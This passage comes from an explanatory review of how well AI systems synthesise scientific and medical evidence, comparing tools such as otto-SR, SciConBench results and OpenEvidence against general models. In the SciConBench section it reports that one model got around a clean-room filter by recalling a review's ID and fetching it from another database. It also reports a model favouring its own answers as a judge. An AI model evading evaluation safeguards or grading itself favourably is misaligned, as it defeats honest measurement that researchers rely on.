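| Surrogate | Collecting data | Generates data that are hard to obtain, such as simulated answers from human participants |
| Quant | Analysing data | Finds patterns in data too large or complex for people |
| Arbiter | Peer review | Judges the merit of papers and whether their findings will replicate |

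Literature tools play the role of Oracles. Each role can increase demand for the others, because Surrogates produce data for Quants to analyse, and the resulting papers need Arbiters to judge and Oracles to summarise them.

Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something deeply when they only have an accurate prediction or a neat summary. In the walking example, a reader who knows the pooled effect is 0.26 may feel well informed without knowing why walking would help. Scientists may also think they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those AI can easily test. Interviews about why older people give up walking might get less attention than step counts. Finally, scientists may think a tool is neutral, although it reflects its developers' choices and its training data.

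The evidence for the illusion of depth comes from psychology. People who search the internet for explanations tend to overestimate their own knowledge, and so do students who answer test questions with help from AI. The other two illusions are predictions about what will happen if AI tools become dominant. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to planting a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease.

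Suppose three review teams each have a one-in-five chance of missing a serious flaw in a trial. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they all rely on the same model, and it also has a one-in-five chance of missing the flaw, all three could miss it 20% of the time. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence that the trial is sound, even though the model misses the flaw no more often than each team did.

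The best reply is that the alternative to an Oracle is usually a scientist who has read only a few dozen papers and some abstracts, and who may also feel better informed than they are. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that the illusion of depth is not unique to AI. Human reviewers can also share blind spots, and the two describe how science was a monoculture when nearly all scientists came from the same social groups. An Oracle might even broaden a field by finding work in other languages and disciplines, though that depends partly on whether people use several different tools and still read some of the papers themselves.

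Messeri and Crockett expect these risks to persist as AI improves, and perhaps to grow as it seems more human and people trust it more. So this objection would apply at least as strongly to a human-level AI, especially if most scientists consulted the same one.

### More papers without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe what they call a production-progress paradox across science. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the available measures progress has been steady or slowing. If more papers haven't brought faster progress so far, AI that helps people write more of them may not either. They compare using AI this way to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

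One possible bottleneck is researchers' attention. If a researcher can read 200 papers a year in a field that publishes 2,000, an unknown author's paper has about a one-in-ten chance of being read. If the field publishes 20,000, the chance falls to about one in a hundred. Researchers then rely more on papers that are already famous, and unusual ideas are less likely to catch on. Universities add to the problem by rewarding researchers for how many papers they publish, which is easier to measure than progress.

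Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI could help poor theories persist. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth could predict their movements accurately by adding small extra circles, called epicycles, to the orbits. The theory that replaced theirs was much simpler but at first no more accurate. An AI model can act like a great many epicycles, making a poor theory's predictions accurate. In one experiment they cite, a model trained on 10 million orbits predicted orbits extremely well without learning the law of gravity.

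Their last example is a human mathematician, William Thurston, who proved many of the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the field, partly because his papers were hard to follow and partly because he had already proved the most prestigious results. Thurston thought many interesting questions remained. If AI solves a field's famous problems in ways that few people understand, the same could happen on a larger scale. But since Thurston was human, the objection applies to anyone or anything that solves problems faster than a community can absorb the solutions, and a human-level AI would probably make that worse.

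The paradox is less certain than its name suggests, because nobody has a good measure of progress. One study measured how disruptive papers were by checking whether later papers cited them without also citing their sources, and found that the share of disruptive papers had fallen. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this measure doesn't count the AlphaFold paper as disruptive. Another analysis found that 90% of the discoveries behind the Nobel Prizes of 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. That could mean great discoveries have become rarer, or that committees take longer to recognise them.

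A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay is about systems much like the LLMs of July 2025, whereas AI leaders who promise rapid progress mean very different future systems. AI has since proved famous open problems, which gives this objection some weight because these are important results and not just more papers.

If the bottleneck is attention, a literature tool that can read 20,000 papers and find the unusual one addresses it directly, though it could also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think that Google Scholar already directs readers to well-known papers, and OpenScholar's use of citation counts could have the same effect. They suggest judging a literature tool by whether it saves time without loss of quality, which is usually all that developers measure, and also by how it affects the user's understanding and what would happen to the field if everyone used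 it.

The argument also counts less against narrow systems than against AI in general. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, repeats much of the case and adds that faster tools won't solve science's institutional problems, such as American grant applications that have grown from four pages in the 1950s to more than 100. But he accepts that AI has already advanced fields from protein biology to nuclear fusion, and says those breakthroughs came from systems that people designed for specific scientific problems. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome tools that find errors in papers and code. The gap between output and progress also opened long before AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators' offices, acknowledges. It arose from the work of human scientists under pressure to publish.

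### Errors that a perfect system would inherit

A synthesis can also be wrong because the literature is wrong. Suppose walking has no effect on sleep, and researchers run 20 trials of equal size, each with a standard error of 0.10. By chance, ten find a small improvement and ten find a small decline. Journals publish only the ten that found an improvement.

In this example, a perfect system finds every published trial, copies every number correctly and pools the results. If the results differ only by chance, those in the favourable half average about 0.8 standard errors above the truth, which is 0.08 here.

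| Trials in the review | Pooled effect | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.00 | 0.022 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| The 10 published | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.02 to 0.14 |

The review concludes that walking helps. More research of the same kind makes this error worse, because with 80 trials, 40 of them published, the pooled effect is still 0.08 but the interval narrows to between 0.05 and 0.11. The system's sensitivity is 100% in both cases, because sensitivity is measured only against the papers that a search could have found.

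A careful human reviewer who pooled the same ten trials would get the same answer, and so would a human-level AI, because neither can recover unpublished results by thinking harder. Reviewers can look for a suspicious shortage of small trials with poor results, but that wouldn't help here because all the trials are the same size. They can also search the public registers where researchers record trials before starting them, then ask what happened to the ten that never appeared. Automation could greatly reduce this slow, repetitive work, so a tool that checked registers might reduce the bias instead of passing it on.

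If a language model's developers trained it on the same published literature, it will also have learned that walking helps, so asking it whether the pooled result is plausible isn't an independent check. Errors can then build on one another. If the mistaken review enters the literature, the next system to search it will find ten trials and a review that all agree. Kapoor and Narayanan warn in their letter that later work based on flawed research wastes money and leads scientists in unproductive directions. Messeri and Crockett add that the source of an error becomes harder to find when new models learn from the output of old ones.

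## Can these systems draw correct conclusions from published evidence?

Early language models often failed the much easier test of citing papers that existed. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) gave chatbots the inclusion criteria from 11 systematic reviews about the shoulder's rotator cuff, then compared the papers the chatbots suggested with the ones the reviewers had included. GPT-4, working without retrieval, produced 119 references. It had invented 34 of them (28.6%), meaning that at least two of the title, first author and year were wrong. Only 16 of the other 85 were papers that the reviewers had included.

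Retrieval has mostly changed the kind of errors these systems make. Dementia Researcher's *Using AI for a Literature Review, Without Fake References* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends tools that link to real papers, and such tools are much less likely to invent references. The remaining errors, such as PaperQA2's real citations that didn't support its statements, are harder to notice because someone has to read the cited paper to find them, whereas anyone can expose an invented reference by searching for its title. A literature tool therefore has to pass the harder tests of doing each stage of a review correctly and reaching the right conclusion.

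### Screening, extraction and appraisal

The most striking results for separate stages of a review come from otto-SR. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that its sensitivity in screening was 96.7%, against 81.7% for graduate-level researchers, and its specificity was 97.9%, against their 98.1%. At these rates, if a search returned 10,000 records, of which 100 belonged in the review, otto-SR would find about 97 of the 100 and wrongly include about 208 others, while the researchers would find about 82 and wrongly include about 188.

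| | Relevant papers found | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 97 | 3 | 208 |
| Human researchers | 82 | 18 | 188 |

At these rates, the tool lets through 20 more irrelevant papers than people do but misses 15 fewer relevant ones, which is a clear improvement for a systematic review. The team treated the original reviews' final decisions as correct, so it marked both the tool and the researchers wrong whenever they disagreed with a mistaken decision.

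The team tested data extraction on 4,495 data points from seven reviews. The tool was right 93.1% of the time and the researchers 79.7%. If both had extracted every item, the tool would have made about 310 errors and the researchers about 910. The human error rate is fairly close to what other studies have found. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors, mostly minor ones such as rounding mistakes.

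*AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes Justin Clark of Bond University, who told *Nature* when the first version came out that "it only does two of the big tasks of a review". The system didn't design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. Clark expected software to be able to add new studies to existing reviews within a couple of years, but thought a system that could produce a whole review from scratch would take longer.

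The later version partly addresses this objection by also assessing risk of bias. The team compared the tool's judgements with reference judgements for 345 studies, using three standard checklists. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the tool scored 0.98 on the checklist for randomised trials, 0.95 on one for observational studies and 0.74 on one for diagnostic test studies.

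A tool can score high on agreement without detecting any bad studies. If 95 of 100 trials have a low risk of bias, a tool that called every trial low-risk would score about 0.95 on the simplest version of this measure. The result also conflicts with other evidence. AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings about AI search and review tools, concludes that general-purpose LLMs have not been shown to judge risk of bias well enough to work unsupervised. It adds that pairing them with people helps with simple checklists, but much less when the judgement depends on context.

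As part of the otto-SR study, researchers tried to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews with the tool. According to a May 2026 conference abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, it worked through 146,276 citations in two days. In a typical review it wrongly excluded no studies, and across the twelve it found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had found 64. In the new analyses, results became statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance alone) in two reviews and lost significance in one.

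If those extra studies belong in the reviews, ordinary human reviews miss enough evidence to change some of their results, which is a strong argument for using otto-SR. But two people verified its output before the team pooled the numbers, so the twelve updated reviews don't show what it would conclude by itself. The conference abstract calls the performance "superhuman", while the later version of the paper calls it "high".

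### Other tools and harder material

Systems other than otto-SR can also screen papers well, including in fields outside medicine. Li and colleagues tested 11 LLMs on three topics in materials science, with 200 to 440 expert-labelled papers for each. Seven of the models had a balanced accuracy above 0.90 on every topic, and the best scored between 0.96 and 0.98, all on their lowest reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best, would screen 10,000 records for about $41. Language models should do well at screening because the criteria are explicit and a title and abstract usually contain enough information to apply them.

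Searching is less reliable. Elicit is a popular research assistant that uses language models to find papers and extract data from them. AI Search Evidence Wiki reports that a higher share of Elicit's results were relevant than in the searches behind completed reviews, but that Elicit found fewer of the relevant papers. Repeating a search could also give different results. This makes Elicit useful to a scientist who wants a quick overview of a field, but poorly suited to a systematic review. Its accuracy at extracting data varied with the field and the type of information.

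Extraction also gets much harder when papers don't report their results in a standard way. A paper on an outbreak might give separate death rates for children, adults and hospital patients, and a model has to find each number and match it to the right group. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), researchers from Oxford, Imperial College London and elsewhere used a dataset covering 16,248 articles to test five LLMs against expert reviews of diseases such as Ebola, Lassa fever and Zika.

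The team separately scored whether a model noticed that a paper contained a given type of data, whether it produced the right number of records, and whether the details in those records were correct. For the number of records, a model that listed five outbreaks when the paper contained two got credit for two and a penalty for three. The models were fairly good at noticing relevant data, with average F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.80, but none averaged more than 0.67 on the details. On epidemiological parameters, such as how many people each patient infects, none reached 0.60. The best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.2 on outbreaks.

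These scores are far lower than otto-SR's 93.1%, but the two tests measure different things. otto-SR's figure is its accuracy over a fixed list of data points, which doesn't penalise a tool for inventing extra records or splitting one record into two. The five models were also scored against data recorded by human experts, who make mistakes and sometimes have to choose between reasonable ways of recording the same result, so a second team of experts wouldn't have scored 1 either. Newer models may well do better, but the researchers concluded that these five were not reliable enough to work unsupervised in a field that informs public health policy. They couldn't test two Claude models, which refused the task, possibly because it involved dangerous pathogens.

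The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *AgentSLR*, claimed performance comparable to human researchers and a 58-fold speed-up, from about seven weeks per review to 20 hours. The later abstract makes neither claim. The 58-fold figure seems to count nights and weekends, since seven weeks contain 1,176 hours. If the people worked 40 hours a week, they spent 280 hours, and the speed-up was 14-fold. Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from 'weeks to hours'* (2026) describes a paper from Oxford and Imperial that reports a speed-up of nearly 20-fold and says that reviews will still need human oversight.

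Any of these figures would be a large saving, but the time people spend on oversight reduces it. If a machine does a 280-hour review in 20 hours and people spend 60 hours checking it, the whole process is 3.5 times as fast. AI Search Evidence Wiki notes that writing prompts and verifying output can offset the time saved, and that some tools save time but find fewer relevant papers. *Human, AI, or Both?* compared screening by two people, by a person with AI and by AI alone on 4,252 records, and concluded that AI should assist reviewers but not replace them, because it can discard relevant articles.

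### Cochrane's own trial

Most of this evidence comes from people testing their own tools on completed reviews. Harasgama (2026), a survey of the research, found a lack of studies that compare AI approaches at a given stage or test them in practice. This gap affects reviewers. In a 2022 survey cited by Tahmasebi and colleagues, 89% of respondents had used an automation tool, but many had given tools up, and the most common barrier was not knowing how well a tool worked.

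Cochrane's study CESAR, short for Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review methods, uses an adaptive platform trial, a design from drug research that tests several treatments against one shared control group. Researchers can drop a treatment that does badly and add a new one without restarting the trial. This design suits AI because a conventional trial might take two years, by which time companies would have replaced the models it tested.

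Cochrane plans to try a range of tools in roughly 15 updates of its reviews and compare them with traditional methods while author teams carry out the updates. The protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, August 2026), covers screening, data extraction and risk of bias. The study has no reported results yet.

CESAR should give much better evidence about time and errors in real use than exists now. But updating a review is easier than doing a new one because people have already chosen the question, the criteria and the search. Fifteen reviews is a small number if several tools share them. The study also won't show whether an AI system can draw the conclusion, because it covers the same three stages as the later version of otto-SR.

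### Testing whole conclusions

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) test this in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* with SciConBench, a benchmark they built from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews. An LLM turned each review's objectives into a question, and the review's own conclusion served as the reference answer. For the main experiment, they used 268 reviews published after January 2025, when the most recent model's training data ended, so that none of the original models could have learned the answers in training.

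Each system had to write a one-paragraph conclusion. LLMs then split this paragraph and the authors' conclusion into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information. Another LLM checked every fact. Precision measures how well the answer agrees with the review:

precision = S × (1 − C)

S is the share of the answer's facts that the review supports, and C is the share that it contradicts. Facts that the review neither supports nor contradicts lower S but don't affect C. Recall is the share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the answer covers.

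Suppose a system answers the question about walking and sleep with 20 facts, and the review supports ten, contradicts two and doesn't mention the other eight. Half the facts are supported and 90% are not contradicted, so precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the review's conclusion contains ten facts and the answer covers four of them, recall is 0.4 and F1 is about 0.42.

A system with web access could find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion. To prevent this, Jung and colleagues built software they call a clean room, which inspects everything a search returns before the model receives it. It removes pages from Cochrane's site, search results whose titles contain "Cochrane" or the title of a Cochrane review, and anything published after the review. When a model opens a web page, the software also blocks text that mentions Cochrane or the review by name. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got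 around this by recalling the review's identification number and requesting the article from a different database. The team then blocked this method.

The table gives F1 scores for some of the systems.

| System | Memory only | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
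| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |

OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the best of the original systems, lost a third of its score in the clean room. The other rows show that once the systems could no longer find the published answer, searching the literature gave them almost no advantage over answering from memory, and GPT-5.1 did slightly worse when it searched. Most of their gain from the open web seems to have come from finding someone else's synthesis.

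The clean room could also have lowered scores by removing useful material, since many good medical papers mention Cochrane. Jung and colleagues checked 150 search results and pages by hand and found that about 93% of what the filter removed did risk giving away the answer. Over-filtering therefore probably explains only a small part of the drop.

In September 2026, the team tested seven newer models on 185 reviews published since July 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest in the clean room, at 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The questions differ from the original 268, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress. Companies have released stronger models since.

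### What the systems got wrong

Jung and colleagues also read the complete logs of 20 randomly chosen runs to see where the answers went wrong. The system failed at synthesis in 18 runs and searched badly or chose the wrong sources in six, with some runs having both problems. The systems usually found relevant evidence but misreported what it showed. The sample is small, but the difference between the two counts is large.

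The systems often overstated certainty. They claimed that a treatment worked when the evidence was "very uncertain", sometimes after retrieving the Cochrane review that described it that way. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that high-quality evidence showed that the DASH diet, a diet for lowering blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review had found the evidence inconclusive and rated its certainty low to very low. Systems also reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. A fabricated number next to a genuine citation is probably more dangerous than a fabricated citation because it looks as though someone has checked it.

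Other answers got the direction of the effect wrong. When asked about surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research cited two large trials, STICH and STICH II, and reported that early operations did not significantly improve survival or recovery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may reduce deaths and improve recovery. Neither trial showed a clear benefit, so the system may have described them accurately and still given the wrong overall answer, because a review has to consider them together with all the other trials.

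Many answers were also too general. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee reported that most of the language models they tested tended to summarise scientific papers in broader terms than the papers used. For example, "The participants who walked slept better" might become "walking improves sleep". The change is easy to miss because the second sentence sounds like a faithful summary, but it extends a finding about one group to everyone. Who took part in the study could be the most important detail for a reader deciding whether to recommend walking to someone in a care home.

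### How much the low scores mean

F1 penalizes facts that the review doesn't mention as well as false ones, so a score of 0.337 doesn't mean that two-thirds of what a system wrote was false. In the clean room, o3-deep-research produced about 30 facts per answer. The reviews supported 45% of these, contradicted 6%, and didn't mention 49%. Some of the unmentioned facts were probably true. An answer that covered all ten facts in a review's conclusion and added 20 true facts that the review didn't mention would have an F1 of only 0.5, even though it contained no errors and omitted nothing.

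The contradictions are harder to excuse. At 6% of 30 facts, there are about two per answer, and 73% of the system's answers contained at least one. A doctor reading an answer with two contradictions has no easy way of telling which two of the 30 statements conflict with the best available review.

The judgements are also uncertain. When two doctors independently checked whether a review supported a fact, they agreed 69% of the time. They agreed more often on recall, at 83%, and the LLM that scored the answers agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other. Small differences between systems therefore mean little, though this noise wouldn't explain the gap between 0.337 and a perfect score.

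The biggest gap in the study is that no independent human experts answered the same questions. Jung and colleagues submitted the published conclusions of 100 of the reviews, and these scored 0.95. That shows the scoring process loses little information, but it provides almost no evidence of how well another expert would do. A second team might emphasise different outcomes or word its conclusion differently, and would lose marks for either. The study also compares an answer that cost about 78 cents with a review that can take more than two years. An expert with an afternoon and the same search tools might not do much better than the best systems, and testing a few dozen experts this way would make the scores much easier to interpret.

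Another objection is that the clean room tests something most users don't need. If a good review already exists, an assistant ought to find it and report its conclusions. The open-web scores don't measure this ability very well either, because the systems were told not to use Cochrane reviews.

However, Jung and colleagues tested three services that the public and doctors use, without the clean room or that instruction. Google's AI Mode scored 0.361, its AI Overview scored 0.384, and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522. At least half of each service's answers contradicted the Cochrane review on at least one point, and even OpenEvidence covered only about half of the facts in the review's conclusions. So these services often fall short even when a published synthesis already exists. The clean-room score matters more to scientists, who usually want a synthesis because nobody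 has published one yet.

### Why strong parts can produce weak conclusions

The otto-SR and SciConBench results can both be right, because a system can do the early stages of a review perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the earlier walking example, the care-home trial left the pooled result too uncertain for reviewers to conclude that walking helps. A system that found every trial and copied every number correctly would score 100% for both screening and extraction. If it then wrote "walking improves sleep in older adults", its conclusion would still be wrong, and the conclusion is all that most readers remember.

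Small errors add up over a long process, but they can't be the main cause of these systems' wrong conclusions, despite being a common explanation. If a review needs one number from each of ten trials, otto-SR's accuracy of 93.1% gives it a 49% chance of getting all ten right, compared with 10% for human researchers, whose accuracy is 79.7%. If accumulated errors were the main cause, human reviews should be much worse than otto-SR's, yet they are the standard for judging the machines. Most extraction errors are too small to matter, and pooling reduces the effect of the rest. But no later step can reduce the effect of an error about certainty or direction made at the last step.

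The AI also had to do much more of the work in SciConBench than in the otto-SR test. People gave otto-SR a question, written criteria and a list of citations, set the order of its steps, and checked its output before pooling the results. The agents in SciConBench got a question and a search tool, and had to decide for themselves which studies to use, how much to trust them and when to stop. otto-SR did well with GPT-4.1 and o3-mini-high, both older than GPT-5.1, so the strength of the model is unlikely to explain the difference in results. The narrower task and the human checks probably explain more of it, although nobody has run otto-SR on SciConBench to find out.

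These results support the weak form of the claim for screening, and for extraction where studies report their results in a standard way. Users still have to check the output and interpret it. For the strong form, it matters which of the remaining failures need better judgement and which need only better software. Ordinary software could check that every number in an answer either appears in a source or follows from a calculation, which would catch most fabricated statistics. It could also compare an answer's statements about certainty with those in any review the system retrieved. But if no review exists, someone or something has to decide how far to trust the trials and which of them to combine.

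## Do specialised tools do better than general-purpose models?

OpenEvidence did better on SciConBench than Google's two AI search products, which suggests that specialised tools have an advantage, although Google's free summaries are not the strongest general-purpose AI. Two research teams compared OpenEvidence with stronger models in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. The answer matters because the service is widely used. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article about a study in the medical journal JAMA, more than 950,000 American clinicians asked it 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026.

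### A study that favoured the general models

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant from the publisher of a widely used medical reference work. The comparison used 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI published with scoring criteria written by doctors. It also included 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve clinicians graded the answers to these real queries without knowing which system had written them, with three scoring each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety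 and clarity.

The table combines those grades with the benchmark scores that appear in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
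| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models did better on all three tests, and all twelve clinicians ranked them above the clinical tools. Some of the exam differences were tiny. For example, Claude answered 451 of the 500 questions correctly and OpenEvidence 448. The gap on real queries is stronger evidence, because the clinical tools did no better there than the free summary above Google's search results.

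The study's preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), had no doctors grading answers. It relied on two benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench, and an OpenAI model graded the HealthBench answers. A peer reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, supplied the grader and built the highest-scoring model. The team switched to a majority vote of three models, but those same three were also being tested. Reviewers also pointed out that developers might have trained the general models on the benchmarks' public questions. The team added the hospital queries, which had never been public, and agreed that the doctors' grades should be the main evidence.

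The researchers queried the general models through a direct software connection but had to type questions into the clinical tools' websites, where hidden instructions or length limits might have affected the answers. They also ran the clinical tools on the two public benchmarks in autumn 2025 and the general models in February 2026, so a few months of progress may explain part of the gap on those benchmarks. They ran the hospital queries on every system in February.

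OpenEvidence's lowest score on the hospital queries was 2.84 for clarity, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. That seems a little generous, because its answers also left out safety-critical information, which is a more serious fault than a confusing layout. They later sorted the graders' optional notes on low-scoring answers and found 12 such omissions for OpenEvidence, compared with at most four for any general model. OpenEvidence also had four factual errors, about the same as GPT and Claude with three each.

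UpToDate's score is hard to interpret because it refused to answer 19% of the queries. If graders gave every refusal the lowest score, the answers it did give averaged about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini's. If the average excludes refusals, its answers were worse than Gemini's. A refusal doesn't help a doctor who needs information, but it is a different fault from a bad answer.

The companies reacted angrily. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its software for a competing product and published the paper after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the results. The complaint about reproducibility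 has some merit, because the team published its scoring guide and sample queries but not the full set of queries.

### A study that favoured the clinical tool

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. They recruited 149 doctors and gave each one questions from their own specialty, with answers from two of the four systems. Without knowing which systems they were comparing, the doctors chose the better answer, or called it a tie, on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

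The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

On accuracy, for example, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and called the rest ties, which gives OpenEvidence a win difference of 30.3 percentage points. In the main analysis, where doctors saw the answers without citations, OpenEvidence's average win difference on accuracy against its three rivals was 24.7 points, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on the other four criteria, by 26 to 39 points.

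These wins are clear but mostly not large. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points when the team counted only answers that doctors called "much better".

OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the doctors and paid those who took part. None of the researchers works for the company, and Feng carried out a pre-planned analysis without knowing which system was which. But people bring a tool the questions they expect it to answer well, so the study tested OpenEvidence on questions that suited it. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors the company invited finished the survey, and those who liked the product may have been more willing to respond.

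About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. In an analysis that included answers with and without citations, OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 33.8 points among account holders and by 22.6 points among the other graders. Account holders may have recognised its style or become used to it. Familiarity can't explain the whole result, though, because the lead was still substantial among graders without accounts.

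The team also had doctors compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, which did not come from OpenEvidence. On these questions, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points. That may be a better estimate of its advantage on questions it didn't choose, although the company still recruited the graders.

The study's accuracy ratings also rely on doctors' quick judgements. Doctors took a median of about two minutes per submission to read two answers and judge them on five criteria, which is enough time for an expert to notice a mistake in familiar material but not to look up the evidence. Longer answers tended to win even on accuracy, and GPT-5.5's answers were shorter than their rivals' 83% of the time, which may explain part of its poor result. However, OpenEvidence kept a lead of 17.2 points in the comparisons where its answer was shorter.

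### Why the ranking reversed

Both teams turned on web search for the general models, so neither study compared a tool that could look things up with a model relying on memory. The studies differ in almost every other respect.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real queries | A hospital's private GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real queries | 100 | 620 |
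| Graders | 12 clinicians, with no reported matching by specialty | 149 doctors, matched by specialty |
| Measure | A score for each answer | A choice between two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Through its website | Direct software connection |
| Web search for general models | On | On |

In each study, the real queries came from users of one kind of system, and that kind did better. Doctors may well ask the two kinds of system different questions. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. Many of the questions in Feng and colleagues' sample are simple lookups, such as what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass. Exam questions are even less like daily use. In the JAMA study, 33.1% of questions to OpenEvidence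 were about treatment and only 13.9% about diagnosis, whereas most published tests of medical AI concentrate on diagnosis and exams.

A third study shows that changing the questions can change how systems rank, even when the grading method stays the same. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on Chinese-language medical questions. OpenEvidence came seventh on short cases that stated the question and supplied the necessary facts, but first on full laboratory reports, where systems had to work out what was wrong. Baichuan-M4, a medical model from China, came first on the short cases and second on the reports. The team did not test the general models with retrieval, so the results are weak evidence about general models that can search.

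Differences in the questions can't fully explain why the two main studies got different results, because both used HealthBench. On those questions, OpenEvidence scored 25 points lower than GPT-5.2 when AI graders checked each answer against a list of criteria, but it beat all its rivals when doctors chose between pairs of answers. Bias in the AI graders may be part of the reason, but it probably isn't all of it. When Feng and colleagues asked the three general models to judge the same pairs as the doctors, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and a jury of all three produced rankings that had almost no correlation with the doctors'. Yet the AI judges generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best. The HealthBench criteria may also have rewarded things that doctors don't care about, and OpenEvidence may have improved between the two tests.

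The choice of measure can reverse a ranking by itself. Suppose two systems answer ten questions, and graders score each answer from 1 to 4:

| | Seven questions | Three questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 each | 1 each | 3.1 |
| System B | 3 each | 4 each | 3.3 |

System B has the higher average, but system A gives the better answer to seven of the ten questions, so its win difference is 40 points. A terrible answer lowers an average a lot but counts as only one loss in a win difference. The average is therefore more useful to someone who worries about rare terrible answers, and the win difference to someone who wants to know which tool will usually be more helpful. Feng and colleagues have published their answers, so another team could score them individually and find out how much the choice of measure affected the result.

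The graders were not very consistent. In both studies, two doctors judging the same answers usually came within one point of each other, but their exact judgements agreed only a little more often than chance would produce. Averages over hundreds of ratings can still be informative, and both studies found differences too large to be chance. Neither study establishes which kind of tool is better in general, but together they suggest that OpenEvidence has a moderate advantage on the quick reference questions doctors bring to it, and that general models do better on the more varied requests doctors type into a hospital chatbot.

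The exam scores are already out of date, and MedQA can no longer distinguish between the best systems. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA in September.

### A narrow layer on a language model

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are both built on LLMs. According to TechTarget, the companies have not disclosed which models they started from or how they trained them, but a system that can discuss any branch of medicine in fluent English has almost certainly had broad language training. The companies then adapt the model for medical use, which can include selecting sources, giving it instructions about what doctors need, setting a particular format and training it further on medicine. The studies therefore mostly compare a language model adapted in this way with one that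 has only ordinary web search.

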